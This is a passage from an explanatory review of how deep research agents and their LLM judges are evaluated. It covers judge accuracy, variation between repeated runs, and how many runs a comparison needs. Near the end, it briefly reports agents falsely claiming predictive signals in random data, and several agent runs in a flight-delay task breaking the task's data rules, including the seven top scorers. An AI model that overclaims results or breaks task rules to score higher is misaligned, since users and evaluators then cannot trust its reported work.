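| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 17% | 25% | 4% |

Even the best judge put only 20 of the 33 sets of four (60.61%) in the right order. Some of the drop is expected, because four reports make six pairs and the judge has to get all six right. If Qwen3 judged each pair separately with 81% accuracy, it would get all six right only 29% of the time, but it did much better than that. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 60%, but it got only 33%, so it seems to judge worse when it has to read more reports at once. The sets may also differ in difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best of three reports more often than the better of two.

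When the judges scored each report alone, their accuracy was on average 25 points lower on pairs and 28 points lower on sets of four than when they compared reports. Qwen3 got 52.5% of the pairs right. This is somewhat better than guessing, because ties count as errors and the models gave many reports a score of 80 or 85. But a judge that can't separate two reports is of little use for ranking them, which supports CompareDR's use of comparison. Comparison also has a weakness, since changing the order of the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

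The order this benchmark treats as correct comes partly from language-model judges. The labels began as scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using RACE, and from o3-mini, using ResearcherBench's expert criteria. Three annotators with doctoral training then ranked each set. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues dropped the sets still in dispute and those where people completely disagreed with the original scores. A high result therefore partly reflects agreement with two older judges, on sets where people had no strong objection. GPT-4.1, which did best on pairs, had also been used in an early stage of the scoring for some ResearcherBench reports. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to GPT-5.5 and other current judges.

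### Why the judges chose the wrong report

Liu and colleagues read 52 wrong verdicts by three of the models, all on hard cases, and sorted them by cause.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses criteria other than the rubric's | 63.5% | Rewards recent experiments where the rubric wants an explanation |
| Lacks knowledge | 7.7% | Calls a film's real box-office takings invented |
| Overlooks poor sourcing | 7.7% | Prefers precise figures without any references |
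| Takes structure or length for depth | 7.7% | Rewards diagrams, code and headings |
| Other (the judge gave no reasoning) | 13.5% | None given |

Each 7.7% represents only four verdicts. In one case, two reports gave a Chinese film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so the film took about 15 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. Two judges misread the figure as 154 billion and called it a fabrication, but only in one of the reports. Asking a judge again is unlikely to help if it misinterprets the unit.

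In the sourcing case, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the studies mentioned in one report might not exist, but still chose that report for being specific. This is closer to bias than to a failure to detect the fault. In the structure case, the report the judge chose was four times as long as the other, and it is unclear how that pair passed the 10% limit.

The largest group of errors was about equally common in all three models, so Liu and colleagues argue that combining judges cannot fix it. These errors are also the most debatable, because the judges had not seen the rubric. For example, one question asked whether small language models learn better by trial and reward or by imitating a larger model. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why imitation works better, and the report that did so scored 55.6 against the other's 33.3. All three judges preferred the other report, which had more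 recent sources and detailed experimental results, and many researchers might too.

### Does a rubric help?

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used human labels to test judges with and without rubrics. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 cases from six datasets, including creative writing and medical reviews. Two of the datasets contain deep research reports. One is the set of 200 Chinese reports that experts scored for DeepResearch Bench. The other, RealDeepResearch, has 640 Word documents with their original tables and figures. Four agents wrote these documents for 40 tasks, each worded four ways, with one wording meant to provoke biased reasoning. Two people scored every document for logical structure, presentation and fairness.

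The table shows how often the judges ordered two reports as people did, averaged over eight judge set-ups.

| What the judge receives | DeepResearch Bench | RealDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Task and report only | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| Reference material added | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| Rubric added | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| Both added | 70.3% | 46.6% |

The rubric helped judges much more than the reference did, and using both was no better than using the rubric alone. A tie counted as wrong unless people had also scored the reports equally, and a judge was also marked wrong when it refused to answer or the text was too long for it, so figures below 50% do not mean that judges did worse than guessing. Even with a rubric, the judges' rankings on RealDeepResearch had a Spearman's rho of only 0.24 to 0.38 with people's rankings.

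Chen and colleagues describe two failures. One user asked how to simulate an electric field on a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general instructions for simulation software, with only a few sentences about orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a method from Anthropic for sending data between programs, and the report mainly described a different Anthropic feature. Qwen3-Max didn't detect the error and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Part of each gap may exist because Qwen3-Max scores reports higher than people do in general, which wouldn't affect comparisons between reports if it raised every score equally.

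The order of the two texts also affected the models' verdicts. When the medical reviews in a pair swapped places, GPT-5.2 gave conflicting verdicts in 55.6% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 23.3%.

### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan and colleagues had a panel of three models and a panel of three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, mark the same 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report. Models agreed with analysts more than analysts agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.622. On the 2,867 pairs where each panel was unanimous, the two panels gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time, though these are the easiest pairs to judge.

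RACE's judge also agreed with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, and other studies have found the same. In Li, Tang and colleagues' *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, judges agreed with experts on 72.9% of pairs and experts agreed with each other on 71.1%, after the team excluded reports on which the experts strongly disagreed. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the figures were 68% and 58%, based on only ten pairs of AI-written research reports.

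Such results might mean that the model marks more accurately than the analysts. Luan's analysts agreed with each other on 81.1% of verdicts, and the models agreed with the analysts on 84.8%. If every criterion has a right answer and the analysts make occasional careless mistakes independently of each other, these rates imply that each analyst is right 89% of the time and the models 94%.

But experts also disagree because one of them knows more. Suppose three analysts read the bus report and only one notices that the depot's electricity connection rules out the whole plan. One of the three pairs of analysts agrees, while a judge that also misses the problem agrees with two of the three analysts. The judge matches the experts twice as often as they match each other because it missed the decisive fault.

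The agreement figures don't show which of these explanations is right. They are a fair reason to let a model stand in for one typical analyst on criteria of this kind, but not to treat its verdicts as correct. Luan and colleagues likewise describe their "gold" criteria as reproducible and informative but not independently proven right. Li, Tang and colleagues claim "super-human scoring stability" for their model judges, whose scores differed from each other by 5.8 points on average, compared with 15.4 for their human experts. But models trained on similar text can share blind spots, and then they will agree on their mistakes.

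Planting faults in reports, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the right verdict is known in advance. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on controlled failures in both an agent's process and its results.

A good result for one judge model also doesn't carry over to another. In a small trial by Haque and colleagues, which used reports on eight companies, the judges differed widely on comparisons for OpenAI's reports: GPT-5 matched experts on 75% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 30%. Hwang and colleagues tested six judges on scientific reports and found that overall agreement with people varied much less, although GPT models matched people 10 to 20 percentage points more often on relevance.

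### Hard questions and good agents

Rao and Callison-Burch also had two judges re-mark the reports of three agents on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions and 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2 | 81.0 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0 | 77.1 | 15.1 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 3.9 |

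Both judges ranked the agents in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 individual questions, compared with about 11 expected by chance. They chose the same winner on 57% of questions.

The two judges agreed more about which questions were hard than about which agent answered best. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges' scores for each agent across the 65 questions and found a Spearman's rho between 0.54 and 0.82. For the order of the agents within a question, rho averaged only 0.43. This may be partly because there were only three agents to rank, so one swap changes the correlation a lot. Still, a benchmark is supposed to show which agent does best, and two judges can disagree about that even when they agree that every agent did badly on a question.

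Claude and Gemini gave different verdicts on 600 of the 2,793 combinations of criterion and report, and in three quarters of these cases Gemini accepted what Claude had rejected. Switching from Claude to Gemini changed the gaps between agents, because it added 15 points to OpenAI's score and only 4 to Grok's. It also cut the lead of Google's agent over OpenAI's from 7.3 points, which is unlikely to be chance, to 3.9, which could be. If Gemini favoured Google's agent because Google also makes Gemini, the lead should have grown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge in an earlier study of the same agents, had put OpenAI's agent first by one point. Nobody has checked the disputed verdicts by hand, so it is unknown whether Claude was too strict or Gemini too lenient.

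## Repeating the same question ten times: how much the reports change

Even a perfect judge would give an agent varying scores if the agent wrote a different report each time it got the same question. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in the reports by running an agent ten times on each question and calculating how much of the content the runs had in common.

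### From ten reports to one number

A language model first reduces each report to its final answer, its findings and its citations. The findings are atomic claims, as in ClaimProbe, and the citations are web addresses. Two runs rarely word a finding the same way, so the model groups findings that state the same fact. "A bus covers 160 km at −10 °C" and "At ten below zero, range falls to 160 km" would count as one finding. Citations match only if their addresses are identical after some tidying.

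Each run then becomes a vector, which is a list of ones and zeros with one place for every finding that appeared in any of the ten runs. A 1 means that the run contains the finding. Zhai and colleagues scale each vector to a length of one, so that long reports don't count for more than short ones. If *x* and *y* are the scaled vectors of two runs, then

variance = ½ × the average of |*x* − *y*|² over all pairs of runs

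Multiplying out the square gives |*x*|² + |*y*|² − 2*x*·*y*. Both lengths are one, so this equals 2 − 2*x*·*y*, and half of that is 1 − *x*·*y*. *x*·*y* is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For lists of ones and zeros, it equals the number of shared findings divided by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of findings in the two runs. The variance is therefore one minus the average cosine overlap. It is 0 if all runs contain the same findings and 1 if no two runs share any.

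Suppose the council's agent reports four findings in each of two runs. The first run covers price, running costs, winter range and noise, and the second covers price, winter range, subsidies and chargers. Scaling turns each 1 into ½. The vectors differ by ½ in four places, so the squared distance is 4 × ¼ = 1, and half of that is 0.5. The other method gives the same result, because the overlap is 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.5.

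The two formulas agree only when both reports have citations. A report without citations has a vector of zeros, which cannot be scaled to length one. Under the distance formula, two such reports count as identical, and comparing one of them with a report that has citations gives 0.5 instead of 1.

The calculation for citations is the same. Each run gives only one answer, so the variance for answers is the share of pairs of runs whose answers differ.

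The measure does not account for what the findings mean, so a contradiction between runs adds no more to the variance than a change of topic, even if the contradiction would change the council's decision. If one run puts the payback period at nine years and another at fourteen, they have two unshared findings, just as they would if one had discussed noise and the other subsidies.

### Where the differences enter

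Zhai and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation at each step of an agent's work. When *searching*, the agent may word its queries differently and get different pages. When *summarising*, it may take different facts from the same page. When *inferring*, it may draw different conclusions from the same notes. Each step also inherits differences from earlier steps.

To compare these sources, the team varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. At 0 the model always chooses the most likely word, and at higher values it chooses less likely words more often. The team set the temperature to 0 for every activity except one, where they raised it to 0.5 or 1.0 in the first, second or third step, or in all three.

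In each of the resulting 24 settings, the agent ran ten times on the same 20 questions from WebWalkerQA, a benchmark that requires navigating websites. The agent used Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. Its search service was designed to return the same results for the same query, and all the experiments ran within 50 hours, so changes on the web should have contributed little to the differences between runs.

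The table averages the published results over the relevant settings.

| Where the team added randomness | Variance of answers | Variance of findings | Variance of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Second step only | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Third step only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| All three steps | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Searching only | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Summarising only | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
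| Inferring only | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Randomness has the largest effect when it is introduced early. Adding it to the first step alone caused almost as much variation as adding it to all three steps. Of the three activities, inferring contributed the most variation, though by a modest margin.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) also suggests that interpretation varies more than fact-finding, in a test that involved no searching. A DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The similarity between runs averaged 0.66 overall and 0.75 for descriptive questions, such as what data the paper used. Answers to questions that asked for an assessment varied more.

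Over all 24 settings, the variance was 0.76 for findings and 0.44 for citations. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent retrieves fairly consistent sources but takes different things from them. That may be right, but findings and citations were matched differently. A program can match web addresses exactly, whereas a model has to group equivalent findings, and a report had about 90 findings but only six or seven citations. The variance of findings rises if the model counts two wordings of one fact as different findings, and falls if it groups different facts together. The team doesn't report checking the groups against human judgment.

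Variance also rose less consistently with temperature than the paper suggests. Zhai and colleagues write that it increases "monotonically", meaning it never falls as temperature rises, and this is true of the averages they plot. But in the full results, variance rose in 28 of the 36 comparisons between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. With randomness in the second step's summarising, for example, the variance of findings fell from 0.65 to 0.54. If chance can move a result by that much with 20 questions, inferring's lead of 0.07 over searching is uncertain too.

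### Two ways to make runs more alike

Setting the temperature to 0 everywhere is a poor way to reduce this variation when the model runs on another company's servers, because the model's calculations can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. When Zhai and colleagues tried it with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 62% at 1.0.

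They therefore changed the agent in two ways. First, the model fills in a fixed template whenever it summarises or reasons. The reasoning template has separate fields for established facts, open questions, next searches and contradictions. Second, when searching, the model proposes several independent sets of queries, and the agent uses only the queries that appear in every set, or the first set if there are none. The number of sets shrinks to one as the work goes on, because early differences matter most.

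The team tested both on 20 questions from DeepSearchQA, a harder benchmark, again with ten runs per question.

| Version of the agent | Accuracy | Variance of answers | Variance of findings | Variance of citations | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Template for summarising | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Template for reasoning | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
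| Both templates | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shared queries only | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Templates and shared queries | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With everything combined, the average variance fell from 0.69 to 0.47, a drop of about a third. Zhai and colleagues call this a 22% reduction, but the 22 is in percentage points. Accuracy rose by 12 points, to one and a half times the original agent's.

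The remedies evidently made the agent more consistent without making it less accurate. But a gain of 12 points on 20 questions is only two or three more correct answers, and the team gives no margins of error. The original agent was also wrong three times out of four, which leaves a lot of room for its answers to differ. A stronger model might vary less to begin with and gain less from a template.

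Two runs of the improved agent still gave different answers 38% of the time, and two of its reports of equal length would share only about 39% of their findings.

### Commercial products vary too

*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* tested Google's deep research agent in April 2026 by asking it the same open-ended cybersecurity question ten times. A typical report was about 5,300 words long, named 162 distinct entities (such as organisations, products and techniques) and cited 79 web addresses.

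The study measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items two reports share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The council's two runs, with four findings each, share two of six distinct findings, so their index is 0.33. For Google's agent, the median index was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations. The median pair of reports shared only four of 678 combinations of an entity and its source.

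When two reports have the same number of items, a Jaccard index *J* corresponds to a cosine overlap of 2*J* / (1 + *J*). On the scale that Zhai and colleagues use, Google's agent therefore had a variance of about 0.79 for entities, close to their 0.76 for findings, and 0.98 for citations, more than twice their 0.44. Their own agent used a search service that gave repeatable results, and its questions had definite answers that relatively few pages could supply. Google's agent searched the open web on a broad topic, where many pages say much the same. So their finding that sources vary less than facts does not seem to hold for deep research in general.

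Agreement also varied by subject: it was highest on hostile states and hacker groups, of which only a few are well known, and almost absent on security products and techniques. For most kinds of entity, the tenth report was still adding new names at about the same rate as the earlier ones. However, the experiment used a single prompt, and nobody fully checked the software that extracted and merged the names.

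Citations can be much more stable when an agent searches a limited collection. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) put ten questions about the study of science to Asta, a tool that writes literature reports from an index of academic papers. They asked each question twice, four days apart, and between 34% and 95% of the references in the first report appeared again in the second. The least stable question had a Jaccard index of 0.24, still about twenty times the figure for Google's agent. For that question, 25 of the 38 references in the first report were missing from the second, and a researcher who had only the first report could not have known this.

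Ordinary AI search answers are shorter and vary less. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. Every prompt called for a list and was run 50 times for each product and country. Two lists from the same product had an average Jaccard index of 0.60 and began with a different item 32% of the time. Objective questions gave more stable lists than subjective ones, but most of the variation between prompts had no clear explanation, which is another reason not to generalise from one cybersecurity prompt.

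Searching explained little of the variation in these lists, and the evidence suggests that much of it arises after the search. Two ChatGPT answers that used the same query and cited the same websites still differed somewhat.

The choice of measure can make almost any product look consistent or inconsistent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that AI search tools cite, not the individual pages, and found typical overlaps of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) instead compared whole answers about H5N1 bird flu by converting each into numbers that represent its overall meaning. Repeated answers scored 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Gemini, where 1 means identical. This measure mostly shows that the answers are about the same topic. A report advising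 the council to replace its bus fleet now and one advising it to wait would probably also score high, because they discuss the same buses in much the same words.

### Thirteen librarians, one search

In practice, repeated runs often come from different people asking the same question. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), 13 health librarians gave six AI tools the same two requests for medical articles, then asked for more. Between four and eight librarians tested each tool.

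The team's consistency score is the percentage chance that a given librarian saw a given real article supplied by the tool. A score of 100 means every librarian saw every real article.

| Tool | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 87 |
| Perplexity | 63 |
| Claude | 50 |
| Copilot | 32 |
| Gemini | 24 |
| ChatGPT | 21 |

The score can't reach zero, because at least one person saw each article. With six people, the minimum is 17, so ChatGPT's 21 means the librarians saw almost entirely different articles. The same search in PubMed, a database of medical literature, would have given them all the same list.

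These figures describe the tools of August and September 2024, when 81% of the distinct articles ChatGPT listed did not exist. The tools were chat tools, some of the librarians used different versions, and Ettien and colleagues call the score a rough value. The study is better evidence of how inconsistency affects a group than of how current products behave. If several members of the council's transport committee each consult an AI tool and read different studies, they may reach different conclusions without realising why.

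### When variation is harmless or useful

Much of this variation wouldn't matter to a reader. Two runs can cite different pages for the same diesel price, and both pages can be right. If the council asks for three examples of cities with electric buses, each run can choose different cities as long as the examples are good.

Variation can even help a reader who wants to find as much as possible, because a perfectly consistent agent would omit the same things every time. Each new report from Google's agent included things the earlier ones had missed, so someone looking for possible threats would learn more from ten reports than from one.

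In some research, only the best run counts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that try to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. The team treats this as a reason to look for the best run on each problem, which they can identify by its benchmark score. The council has no such score for its reports, and the most impressive of ten could stand out because of a bold claim that is wrong.

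Variation between reports is harmful when it changes a decision or when others must be able to repeat the work. Ettien and colleagues advise against replacing databases with AI tools in systematic reviews, which are supposed to find all relevant studies by a reproducible method.

A user can reduce the harm from this variation by specifying in the prompt what must stay the same. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, asked four deep research tools to review a field of eye research and found that they included the landmark papers inconsistently. The researchers therefore listed the essential papers in the prompt and encouraged the tools to look for others. This also reduced the number of invented references, but the user must already know the essential papers.

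### Ten runs can agree and be wrong

Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer should help if the agent is usually right, as with judges. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) includes a small test of this idea. The test gave nine models a paper stitched together from two unrelated articles and asked how its sections were connected. Each model had five attempts to notice that the sections were unrelated.

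| Model | Attempts that noticed the mismatch | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | Right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 5 | Right |
| ChatGPT-5.3 Instant | 2 of 5 | Wrong |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 5 | Wrong |

A majority vote corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro's two failures but discarded ChatGPT-5.3 Instant's two correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash was as consistent as Claude Opus 4.6, so a user who looked only at agreement between runs would have trusted both equally.

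A larger study, *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, found that taking a majority vote across repeated runs hardly changed GPT-5-mini's performance against human experts. The model made 1,019 assessments of how far flaws in a study might have distorted its results. It repeated each one five times and gave the same rating every time in 62% of cases. In the lists that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected, voting was also unreliable when two items came first about equally often. Even 25 runs identified the more frequent one only 60% of the time.

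The temperature experiment also shows that consistency and accuracy can be only weakly related. Its most consistent setting had an accuracy of 0.34, the joint lowest of the 24, while its most accurate setting reached 0.56 with a findings variance of 0.88. The remedies on DeepSearchQA improved both, so consistency and accuracy don't conflict, but measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other.

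Current commercial models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated share returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. In 110 of the data sets, no predictor had a real connection with the returns.

| Agent | Claimed it could beat the average when there was no signal | All three runs agreed on data without a signal |
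|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 70% |

The second column covers 20 of the data sets, which each agent analysed three times. The agents usually reached the same verdict again, even though they often claimed to have found a signal in pure noise. One reason is that random data can contain a pattern that looks real, and the same pattern is present in every run.

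Liu then added a sentence telling the agents to claim success only if the evidence passed a standard statistical threshold, adjusted for everything they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. On data with a weak but real predictor, Claude's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

Collecting new data for every run would not necessarily expose such an error. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) proves that repeated studies can agree closely on a wrong result even when each collects its own data and every available method is sound. In one example, an analyst has 2,981 ways to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.100, but the analyst tries them all and reports the largest.

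The reported value then averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The spread is small because the largest of many random numbers is predictable. For *L* independent estimates with standard deviation *s*, it is roughly *s* × √(2 ln *L*), which gives 0.40 here, somewhat above the exact figure. The results of repeated studies therefore vary about a third as much as they would if each study had used one method chosen in advance. They are also all wrong by about the same amount, so averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of 0.354, not of the true value.

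Two such studies also have a 1 in 2,981 chance of choosing the same method, so their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The council could have a similar problem if its agent tends to pick the study with the largest fuel savings. Ten runs could then cite ten different studies and still agree on a payback period that is too short.

Biau's model is far simpler than a web search, and the effect depends on always selecting in the same direction. An analyst who instead reports the most extreme estimate, whether high or low, gets results that split into two groups, which would at least reveal a problem. The model also leaves out the possibility that separate web searches rely on pages that all copied the same mistaken figure.

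In Biau's model, the error disappears if the analyst chooses a method with one set of data and calculates the result with another. The council could similarly check the agent's estimate of fuel savings against a trial on its own routes.

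## How many runs a reliable comparison needs

One agent may lead another by a point or two because of luck in which tasks the benchmark includes, which reports the agents happened to write, or which scores the judge happened to give. More data reduces all three kinds of luck, but by different amounts and at different costs.

### Tasks, runs and markings

Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks, an agent writes *R* reports on each, and a judge marks each report *J* times. If the three kinds of luck are independent, then

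variance of the average score = *t*²/*T* + *r*²/(*TR*) + *j*²/(*TRJ*)

Here *t* is the standard deviation between tasks, *r* between runs on the same task, and *j* between markings of the same report. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the score tends to be from the agent's true average on tasks of this kind. Extra markings reduce only the last term, extra runs reduce only the last two, and extra tasks reduce all three.

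Suppose *t* is 15 points, *r* is 8 and *j* is 4. With 100 tasks, one run per task and one marking per run, the variance is 2.25 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 3.05, most of it from the tasks, and the standard error is 1.75 points.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of that first term. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the gap between them. What remains is the variation in the gap itself, since one agent may be better at finance and the other at travel. If *g* is the standard deviation of the gap between tasks, then

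variance of the gap = *g*²/*T* + 2*r*²/(*TR*) + 2*j*²/(*TRJ*)

The 2s appear because the two agents' runs and markings vary randomly and independently. If *g* is 6 points, the variance is 0.36 + 1.28 + 0.32 = 1.96, and the standard error of the gap is 1.40. If each agent had its own set of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 2.47.

| Design (illustrative) | Reports per agent | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap, same tasks |
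|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run, one marking | 100 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 100 tasks, one run, three markings | 100 | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| 100 tasks, three runs, one marking | 300 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 300 tasks, one run, one marking | 300 | 1.01 | 0.81 |

A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance, so the first design can't establish a lead of under 2.8 points. Marking each report more times hardly helps. Even unlimited markings would leave a standard error of 1.28, because the agents would still have written only one report per task. New tasks help most, but they take a lot of work to write.

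### What share of the variance comes from the tasks?

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the variance between tasks divided by the sum of the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task. It is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and its results vary only from run to run.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured variation between runs on two short-answer benchmarks. GAIA tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model answered each question eight times.

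| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 100 | 74.6% | 0.664 |
| GAIA | 165 | 40.0% | 0.621 |

On GAIA, about 62% of the variance came from differences between questions and 38% from differences between runs. Running each question four times instead of once would reduce the variance of the average score to 0.62 + 0.38/4, or about 72% of what it was, and lower the standard error by 15%. Asking four times as many questions, once each, would halve the standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise spending a fixed number of runs on as many questions as possible before repeating any. In their example, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each.

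The ICC is a poor measure of consistency on its own, because it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, the published variances imply that two runs of GPT-5 with web search disagreed about 19% of the time and two runs of GPT-4o only about 9%. Yet GPT-5 had the higher ICC, 0.63 against 0.30, which the team takes as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-4o was right only 6.6% of the time, so it failed consistently, and its ICC was low because its results differed little between questions.

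These results may not hold for long reports, which get partial marks. The team tested only one deep research model and did not check how consistently the LLM judge marked the answers, so some of the variance between runs may come from inconsistent marking.

### Nine runs for two points, 36 for one

In the largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two programs that connect a model to its tools, used two temperatures for each combination, and ran every set-up ten times on all 500 problems. Automated tests decided whether each problem was solved, so there was no judge noise.

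The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation of a full run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores repeatable. In one case, two runs at that setting began with the same 93 tokens, but the model then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and failed, while in the second it looked through a whole directory and solved the problem.

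From the standard deviation *s*, the team calculated how many runs each agent needs for a comparison to detect a true difference *d*:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With *s* at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

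These numbers could be too low or too high for deep research reports. The standard deviation of 1.5 points applies to an average over 500 problems. On a similar pass-or-fail benchmark with 100 problems, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 45 runs. But partial marks usually vary less than pass-or-fail results. With the illustrative values above, a full run on 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.16), or 0.89 points. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take 4 runs, and a 1-point gain would take 13. Choosing between these estimates requires running the same agent on the same report tasks several times.

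The formula also treats the tasks as fixed. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 problems, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

A user with only one task can't average out luck across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two agents using the same model on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that reliably telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A council that tries two agents three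 times each on its own bus question could face a similar risk of the weaker one coming out ahead.

Taking the best of several runs was more useful than ranking the agents, but it risked choosing an invalid run. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven that scored highest, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected rule-breaking runs before choosing the best. For reports, the equivalent would be to check the facts before choosing the best run.

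### Repeated judging is not repeated research

Marking the same reports again is much cheaper than producing new ones, and the marking noise averages out quickly. In *RubricAtlas*, one judge marked 100 reports twice, and the differences gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.1 points for a single report. For an average over 98 tasks, that becomes 4.1/√98, or about 0.42 points. The estimate is approximate because the second marking used slightly shorter instructions.

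Judge noise alone would give the gap between two agents a standard error of about 0.6. Claude's agent led GLM's by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, which implies a standard error of about 1.4. Judge noise therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the gap, and grading the same reports again would do little to show which agent is better.

The intervals in *RubricAtlas* include run-to-run variance, although the paper says they exclude it. The team calculated them from the spread in scores between tasks, and lucky or unlucky runs add to that spread. A single run per task can't show how much of the spread is luck, and therefore whether more runs would help.

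Some benchmarks report margins that reflect little except variation in the judging. *ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scored reports with text and images from 1 to 5. The judge marked a sample of reports three times, and on every quality, the three marks were within half a point of each other for at least 95% of the reports. The main results include 2.71 ± 0.00 for Qwen's agent and 2.70 ± 0.01 for Gemini's. If the first margin were a standard error that included the differences between the 160 tasks, Qwen's scores on those tasks would need a standard deviation below 0.07, which is implausibly small. The margins probably measure how much the average changes when the same reports are marked again, and a reader could easily mistake them for the uncertainty about which agent is better.

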